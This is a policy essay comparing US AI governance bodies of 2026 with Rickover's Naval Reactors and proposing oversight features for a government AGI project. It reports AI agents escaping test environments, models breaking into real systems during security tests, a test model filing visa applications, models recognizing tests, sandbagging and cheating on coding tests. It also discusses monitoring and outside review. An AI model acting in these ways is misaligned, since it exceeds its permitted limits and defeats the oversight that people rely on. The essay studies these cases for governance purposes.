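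The program has grown quickly anyway. The department announced $320 million for AI projects in December 2025, the same week that Gil testified to the House Science Committee, according to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025). It selected nearly 300 projects in July 2026 and had 297 by October. Twelve of these were larger awards totaling $159 million and averaging about $13 million.

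Some scientists suspect that the money for Genesis is coming out of other research. The blog post *NSF National Science Board and politics* (2026), whose writer claimed no inside knowledge, described the complaint that Genesis has no new money, relabels spending the government had already planned, and will send funds meant for universities and laboratories to enormously valuable AI companies. The post also gave the case for Genesis, including the chance that AI will speed up work on hard scientific problems.

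In a November interview with the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the program (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The evidence partly supports those reports. According to AIP, more than $250 million for the awards announced in July came from the department's own budget. CSIS had noted at the start that the order relied on redeploying existing resources, so some research programs could expect to lose money. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that overall federal research funding was also set to fall in 2027.

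The claim about AI companies looks weaker. Universities and national laboratories lead nearly all of the larger projects described in the October announcement, and technology companies have promised to contribute to Genesis, though those contributions may win them customers later. Whether the rest counts as diversion depends on what the department would have funded otherwise. An enzyme project that uses AI may have replaced one that didn't, or it may have replaced a physics experiment.

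Gil's two jobs make the dispute harder to judge. As under secretary for science, he is responsible for the department's wider research, but as director of Genesis he needs money for one program. If Genesis takes too much, Gil is the official who should object. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar but more dangerous conflict of interest over its plutonium plants.

Gil also wants Congress to write Genesis into law, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Congress did this for Rickover's system two years after he retired. Until it does the same for Genesis, a later president can end the program by signing an order.

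### The White House accord

Genesis gives the government no authority over the companies building the most capable AI. On September 29, 2026, Trump dealt with them separately through a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed it, as did Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but declined to sign.

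The accord is one page long and has no penalties. Trump has called it "morally binding". The vice president presented it as a way to work with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Its four commitments had no dates until December 3, when administration officials met the six companies. Each company agreed that by December 31 it would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It must also announce by then a plan for technical controls that "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee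 review compliance by that date.

These dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has named an auditor. But a company can meet the deadline by signing a contract, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The published commitments also don't specify which unreleased models the auditors may examine or who will read their findings.

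Each company pays its own auditor, much as NASA's shuttle program paid for its safety engineers' time, so an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Even an auditor who resists that pressure could only report a dangerous model, because the accord leaves the decision to stop work with the company.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 1 Trump told Axios that he would name an AI czar within three or four days. On October 4 he instead named four people to lead what he called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chair. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national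 intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

All four kept their other jobs. Clayton, a lawyer who had taken the intelligence post only that summer, leads the Force while also supervising the country's intelligence agencies. The wider membership includes the vice president, the secretaries of defense and the Treasury, and the former AI czar David Sacks, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

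Trump asked the Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. It must report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It also aims to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

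The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to do this work. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the leaders divided the work. Clayton and the national cyber director run a group on the accord. Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The president's science advisers will write a separate report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability". According to the White House, attendees did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

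The leaders of Trump's Super Intelligence Force warned companies that week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The warning sounds like something Rickover might have written, but he could take work away from a laboratory that ignored him. The Force had no budget and no authority from Congress when Trump announced it, as Stan reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

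The Force's leaders do have powers through their other jobs. Ferguson, for example, had already opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, over AI agents that escaped from their test environments. Rickover also combined powers from two agencies, but both of his jobs covered the same reactors. The Force's leaders have to use laws written for other purposes, such as protecting consumers.

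Ferguson's position may also discourage companies from reporting problems. The Force wants early warnings, which are most useful when people report mistakes that haven't yet hurt anyone. A company that reports such a mistake may be giving evidence to a group whose vice chair is investigating it. INPO, the power companies' institute, dealt with this problem by keeping its detailed findings secret.

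Clayton may let the AI companies set up their own body to write safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, and INPO may be a model for it. Clayton knows such arrangements from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises an industry body that can fine stockbrokers or bar them from the business. INPO also had the backing of a regulator that could close a nuclear plant, but an American AI body would have no federal licensing agency behind it unless Congress created one.

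### Compared with Naval Reactors

| | Naval Reactors | Genesis Mission | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order that Congress made law | Executive order | President's announcement and the Force's own charter |
| Leader's term | Eight years | None fixed | None fixed; 120 days for its initial work |
| Technical qualification | Required by the order | Not required, though Gil is an engineer | None announced; Clayton is a lawyer |
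| Staff | Its own career engineers and field offices | Existing department and laboratory staff, with outside research teams | Officials with other full-time jobs; no staff of its own announced |
| Control of design | Designs and approves every naval reactor | Department builds the shared platform; research teams design their projects | None; companies design their models |
| Power to stop work | Can keep a reactor from starting | No safety veto in the order, though the department can presumably withhold money or access | None of its own; leaders can use their agencies' powers |
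| Outside oversight | Congress and some expert review; exempt from the nuclear safety board | Congress, through budgets and hearings | No independent overseer announced |

Naval Reactors is the only one of the three whose director must understand the technology and can refuse to let it run. This difference matters less for Genesis than it appears to in the table, because most Genesis projects can fail without endangering anyone. A bad simulation of an underground reservoir, for example, mainly wastes a grant. A director with technical authority would be useful for the exceptions: models that could help someone make a weapon and AI agents that control laboratories.

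The Force's lack of power matters more, because it deals with the companies whose AI agents have already escaped from tests. Those companies hold nearly all the delivery authority over advanced AI in the United States, and under the accord they hold most of the technical authority too. Clayton leads the government's side but directs no one who builds a model. He also has no field offices like Rickover's inside the companies.

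Rickover would probably have asked which of the four leaders was responsible. Clayton chairs the Force and helps run the accord group, so he is the obvious person to hold responsible if a company has no auditor on January 1. But he did not choose the accord's terms, and he can't fine the company for breaking them. He could complain in public, ask Ferguson to look for a violation of some other law, or take the matter to the president.

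## Which design features would suit a government AGI project

The White House accord lets AI companies decide when to stop dangerous work. A government that built AGI would have to make that decision itself or delegate it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes how an American project could handle the decision, without taking a position on whether there should be such a project. She draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance but says almost nothing about them, so readers have to judge her recommendations on their merits.

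She also says little about the project's director. Her design gives most of the power to a board, and much of the paper is about getting an engineer's warning to that board in time.

### From a warning to a vote

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, technical teams would report to the board, senior officials, an audit team and a risk monitoring team. They would report every few months, whenever a model showed a capability on a fixed list, and whenever the project's effective compute had grown by a set factor. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. The choice of factor strongly affects how often teams would report. When she wrote, OpenAI's policy called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If a project's effective compute grew 64-fold, those rules would produce six, three and two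 reports respectively.

For warnings that can't wait for a scheduled report, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system the US government created in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

An engineer may also disagree with her managers about a less immediate danger. Hastings-Woodhouse would give her a dissent panel like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which three people review the complaint, ideally experts from outside the engineer's chain of command. The engineer could stay anonymous by having someone else argue her case, and she could appeal. The panel would have to try to settle the question, whereas some government dissent channels only pass the complaint upward. Federal law already protects contractors' employees who report "a substantial and specific danger" to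 the public. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up makes a catastrophe less likely, because an engineer may not be able to prove that a danger from AI is specific.

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting one designated person. That person would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need more senior approval. Whoever halted the run might have to justify the pause in writing within an hour, and the board might take over within several more hours. The president could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes that a saboteur could abuse the staff's right to halt runs, and offers a weaker version in which staff request a pause and the audit or risk team quickly decides.

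The board would also vote at fixed checkpoints: before the main training run, after it, before anyone in the project used the model for research, and before the model got access to new systems or data. At each one, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. If the team couldn't make the case, the work would stop. By contrast, during Columbia's last flight, NASA expected its engineers to prove that the foam strike was dangerous.

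Passing a checkpoint would take a supermajority. Suppose the board has five members, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of judging a system correctly.

| Votes needed to proceed | Chance of approving an unsafe system | Chance of approving a safe system |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 53% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 17% |

Requiring a fourth vote prevents most of the dangerous approvals, but the board then rejects nearly half of the safe systems. Both estimates also assume that the five members err independently, which is optimistic. If they all rely on the same briefing from the project, they may all make the same mistake, and requiring an extra vote will hardly help. Groves's three-man committee had this problem because it learned about the bomb project largely from Groves.

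Hastings-Woodhouse deals with this partly by giving the board two sources of information besides the builders. The audit team would check whether people followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. The risk monitoring team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint and take no part in managing it. In 1983 a National Research Council report on chemical hazards supported keeping risk estimation distinct from risk management, but warned that separating the staff could hamper communication. She would separate them anyway and have them meet often. A third group, separate from the builders, would track rival countries' progress, because the builders might exaggerate it to justify going faster.

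Nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a system much more capable than today's, so a project that followed her rules strictly would probably have to pause, and she accepts this. She wants a national laboratory to work on ways of checking that other countries have paused too, perhaps with chips that block forbidden computations. This would be difficult because computations in a data center leave no trace that inspectors can measure the way they measure uranium enrichment at a plant.

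### Choosing and limiting the leader

A project with a strong board would still need a director, and Naval Reactors offers the best evidence for appointing a technically qualified one to a long fixed term. Its directors get eight years, while Admiral Watkins had only four to change the weapons plants. A director who expects to stay also has to deal with the results of any shortcut. The best argument for enforcing the limit is Rickover, who was still running sea trials at 81.

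An eight-year term may be too long for AI. A director who took office in December 2018 would have started before OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that often became incoherent within a page. Requiring the director to have technical knowledge would do little to slow the project or weaken its secrecy, but in AI most qualified candidates would come from the leading companies and may own shares in them. Operation Warp Speed let Moncef Slaoui keep his drug company shares, while Ian Hogarth agreed to sell his AI investments before running Britain's taskforce. Hogarth's arrangement seems better, even if it deters some good candidates.

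The navy's record since 1982 also supports planned succession, because seven later directors kept the reactors running without an accident. A program that trains its own future leaders can also pass on bad habits, as the exam cheating at Charleston showed. The main drawback is weaker secrecy, since a deputy who can take over at short notice has to know nearly everything the director knows. But an AGI project that only one person fully understood would be in serious trouble if that person fell ill.

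The space shuttle supports Rickover's case for making one person answerable for safety, because so many managers signed the launch certificate that nobody was really accountable. The Green Run counts against it, because the one person who decided that the weather was good enough to release radioactive iodine, Jack Healy, was wrong. A named person needs enough time and evidence to decide, and a colleague who is free to disagree. She will also become a bottleneck if every test result has to go through her.

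Warp Speed is the strongest case for separating delivery authority from technical authority. The Food and Drug Administration's argument with the White House over vaccine standards lasted about two weeks, and manufacturing continued in the meantime. Naval Reactors is a counterexample, because it both develops and judges its reactors. But Rickover did not need to please the admirals who wanted ships at sea, and in an AGI project the person most eager for results might be the president. The split would also take people and computing power from the builders, because good evaluators are often good researchers and both groups need the same chips. The two groups should therefore have separate budgets, or the safety staff will be like the shuttle's safety engineers, whose time the program could decide not to buy.

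### Warnings and stop-work rights

An AGI project should copy Rickover's rule that a manager may comment on an inspector's report but may not rewrite it. Engineers never got the photographs they requested of the space shuttle Columbia's wing, partly because their request had gone through the wrong office. One weakness of Rickover's method was that every report ended up with him. Sending each report to the director and the board at the same time would fix this. The project would lose some secrecy, and the board would have to spend time on reports that mostly turned out to be unimportant.

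Stop-work rights have a good record on aircraft carriers, where the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can halt a landing. Hastings-Woodhouse also cites the cord that Toyota factory workers can pull to stop the production line, and the training that teaches junior airline crew to challenge a captain. But NASA's managers also believed that anyone could stop work, yet nobody spoke up when an official asked for final comments on the Challenger launch. For people to use the right, they have to see a colleague use it without suffering for it.

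False alarms might delay a project less than managers fear. If staff stopped training ten times in a year, for two days each time, and nine of the alarms were false, the project would lose 18 days to false alarms, or about 5 percent of the year. Pausing AI training is also safer than shutting down some other technologies. When the Thresher's reactor shut down, the submarine lost the power it needed to reach the surface. An AI project can save a half-trained model and continue later.

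These practices are part of a larger set of ideas that AI safety writers have borrowed from research on high-reliability organizations. Some recommend *Managing the Unexpected*, by the organizational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe. *Managing the Unexpected* advises organizations to study small failures, distrust simple explanations, watch what people are actually doing, practice recovering from surprises, and let whoever knows most about a problem decide what to do. Several of these suit AI well. For example, when a model cheats on a coding test without doing any harm, its developers can try to find out why before it does something worse.

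Other parts of the research fit AI less well. A carrier's crew repeats the same operations thousands of times, while an AI laboratory keeps changing what it builds. AI writers also tend to treat high reliability as something a company can decide to adopt, but the Berkeley researchers were describing organizations that already had long records, which a new AGI project would not have. Some of these writers argue that an organization can have only one top priority, so safety will suffer whenever speed comes first. That may be true of a startup, but American nuclear plants raised their output and cut their emergency shutdowns over the same twenty years.

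### Boards, reviewers and the law

The Energy Department spent more than a decade on an earthquake warning from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can only advise. The Food and Drug Administration got its way within weeks because no company could distribute a vaccine without its approval. This is good evidence for giving a board the power to make binding decisions. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had the power to close the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, let it keep running with a hole in its reactor lid, partly out of concern for the owner's costs. An AGI board would need both the legal power to impose a delay and members willing to use it.

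Choosing those members would be harder than choosing nuclear engineers. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and familiarity with these ideas strongly predicted how they saw the danger. Whoever writes the job description will therefore partly decide how the board votes. Hastings-Woodhouse would recruit from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and from the government's AI testing center. That is sensible, but the pool of candidates is small, and a president who disliked their views could look elsewhere. The law would also have to cover vacancies, because a board with only three members could not reach the required four votes.

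She would limit the board to technical safety and leave strategy to the wider policy establishment and the group that tracks rival countries. This would make the board less of a rival government, though she admits technical safety and strategy are hard to separate. A member who thinks China is close may accept, in good faith, a risk they would otherwise refuse.

Outside reviewers with security clearances would help the board catch problems that the project's own staff missed. Emilio Segrè did this at Oak Ridge when he noticed the dangerous uranium, because he came from a laboratory where people understood the danger. A clearance isn't enough, though. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could see the Atomic Energy Commission's secrets, and they mostly pressed for more weapons. Each new reviewer also gives foreign spies another target, so a government could reasonably clear ten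 people for this but not a thousand.

Writing all of these arrangements into law would make them harder to abandon. Congress kept Rickover's system in force after he left, and it restored the nuclear safety board's access to the weapons plants after the Energy Department tried to restrict it. Company promises are easier to change. An earlier Anthropic policy, quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse, accepted that the company might have to pause. A critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) complains that a later version dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

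Laws can be hard to change. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 left one agency both promoting and licensing nuclear power for 20 years. Passing a law also takes time and makes parts of a secret project public. Congress could write the lasting powers into law, such as who can stop the work and who can see the evidence, and let the board update the technical thresholds.

### Where reactors and AGI differ

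Reactor engineers broadly agree on what a disaster is and how to estimate its likelihood. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can ask designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nothing comparable exists for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk, and that companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could verify. A model may score well on behavioral tests only because it learned in training to do well on them. A technical authority for AGI would have to invent many of its standards while enforcing them.

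An AI model also differs from a valve in that it can sometimes recognize a test, and it may then behave better than usual or hide what it is able to do. By the rule used for reactor accidents, 1,000 trials without a failure would rule out a failure rate above about 0.3 percent (3/1,000), but only if the model acts the same way when it thinks nobody is testing it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

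Models can also make the opposite mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes models that broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. The tests' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had set up the test environment incorrectly, and the systems were real.

Rickover trained his own engineers to judge contractors' work, whereas most of the people who understand the most capable AI models work for the companies that build them. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a national project might absorb most of these people. That would give the government the knowledge it needs but leave few outside experts to review the project.

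AI also changes much faster than reactors did. The navy could learn from the same reactors for years, but an AI laboratory may replace its best model within months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned in November that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. The pace may rise further if AI systems do the research. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of a project that moves 30 times faster than before and so might need 30 times as many hours of human review. A one-week pause would then delay as much progress as the project used to make in 30 weeks. Pauses would set the project back most when they were most needed, which is a good reason for the fixed limit she wants on the speedup.

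For a single leader, the most important difference between AGI and naval reactors is the political power that AGI might provide. It might help its controller win an election, spy on critics or replace staff who disagreed with him, none of which Rickover's reactors could do. A long term and loyal staff would protect a director from a reckless president, but they would also protect a director who wanted power for himself. Hastings-Woodhouse wants plans for responding to an attempted coup inside the project, possibly including military intervention, but she leaves the wider problem of concentrated power outside her paper. A government that copied Rickover's job would have to solve that problem, perhaps by ensuring that the director could never give the most capable model secret instructions alone.

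### What outside reviewers can establish now

Anthropic's work with METR is a useful trial of outside review. The company's *Risk Report* resembles a safety case. It breaks the argument into claims, such as that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from certain kinds of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend).

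Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk from its models in July had been low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

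This was a fairly light review. METR's three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it did not remove anything. Even so, Jurkovic and colleagues could tell that the argument did not fully support its conclusion, and could warn the public about evidence it had not seen. They could not establish that the safeguards would hold against a more capable model, so their reassurance will weaken as models improve. An engineer's approval of a sound pressure vessel, by contrast, can stay valid for decades.

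METR had found a similar gap in Anthropic's February report, which argued that there was very little risk of the company's models automating research with catastrophic results. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It noticed, for example, that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Outside reviewers can reliably catch this kind of error, which matters when a survey is small.

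Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers much better access, including company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk staff. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish, but it can still require them to remove certain categories of information. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

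METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on this kind of access. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) gives one reason to look at the private figures. Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, but in the private version its central estimate was just below double, and it thought it might already have passed that point. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

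Better access did not give the public much more to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. Researchers at both organizations were also unsure how to weigh much of that evidence, which had several plausible interpretations, and more documents can't fully make up for the lack of a method of measurement.

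Outside scrutiny still led Anthropic to a break-in it had missed. The company's first search for security incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work. While gathering transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth break-in. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and used one of its own models to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. It found no other incident as serious, but that result is only as reliable as the model that did the reviewing. A government project would face the same problem, because it would produce far too many records for people to read them all.

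Britain's AI Security Institute has been useful in a similar way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that the institute saw a Claude model go beyond the intended limits of a hacking test, affecting real people and organizations, in nine of 43 runs (21 percent). The test had internet access and none of the usual safeguards against hacking, so the rate is a poor estimate of how often the public version would do the same, but it is a strong reason to investigate.

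Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, which helps with financial conflicts of interest but not with social ties. The objection about revocable authority is the hardest to answer, because even a candid reviewer can't stop a training run and may lose access later. A government project could give its reviewers a legal right to keep their access.

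### One warning under three structures

Suppose a government AGI project is six weeks into training a new model when an engineer notices that the model does much worse on a hacking test if the instructions mention an evaluation. The model may be hiding what it can do, or the extra words may confuse it. Earlier that day, intelligence analysts estimated that China was three months from a comparable system. The president expects the training run to finish by the end of the month.

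In a project organized like Groves's, the engineer warns her supervisor, whose deadline depends on the run. A safety officer can advise him to stop but can't order it. Another team saw something similar on Monday, but the security rules kept the two teams from discussing it. The warning may never reach the director. If the supervisor does pass it on, the director can stop the run in five minutes, but he is also in charge of intelligence about China and has promised the president a result. Nobody outside his office knows enough to argue with him, so he may continue the run without having to explain why.

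In a project like Rickover's, she writes a signed report that her supervisor can't alter, and someone telephones the director that night. He understands the test and asks whether earlier models did the same thing. On Wednesday morning he stops the run and has four people try different wording. By Friday he probably has better evidence than any committee could have gathered in the same time. He also knows that the intelligence estimate came from people he doesn't control. But no standard specifies how large a gap between the two sets of scores is too large. If he decides on Friday that the extra words were confusing the model, he may well be right, but training resumes that afternoon without anyone else having to agree.

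Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, the engineer contacts the designated person and the run stops on Tuesday night. She sends a written justification within the hour, and the board has the case by morning. A separate intelligence group tells the board that the three-month estimate rests on one source and the true figure could be anywhere from two months to a year. This matters because some Manhattan Project scientists later thought mistaken estimates of enemy progress had made them less cautious.

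The board asks for a safety case, which takes the technical team three weeks to write. New wording has removed most of the gap in the scores, but nobody can explain the rest. Three members vote to resume and two vote against, but the rules require four votes to resume. The project still needs a director as capable as Rickover, because the board can reject a bad experiment but can't design a better one.

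Even if the three-month estimate is right, the United States has used three weeks of its lead and has about ten left. The director can run more tests or ask the board to approve a smaller run with fewer permissions. The president can press the two members to change their minds or ask Congress to change the voting rule, but members of Congress will want to know why the run stopped.
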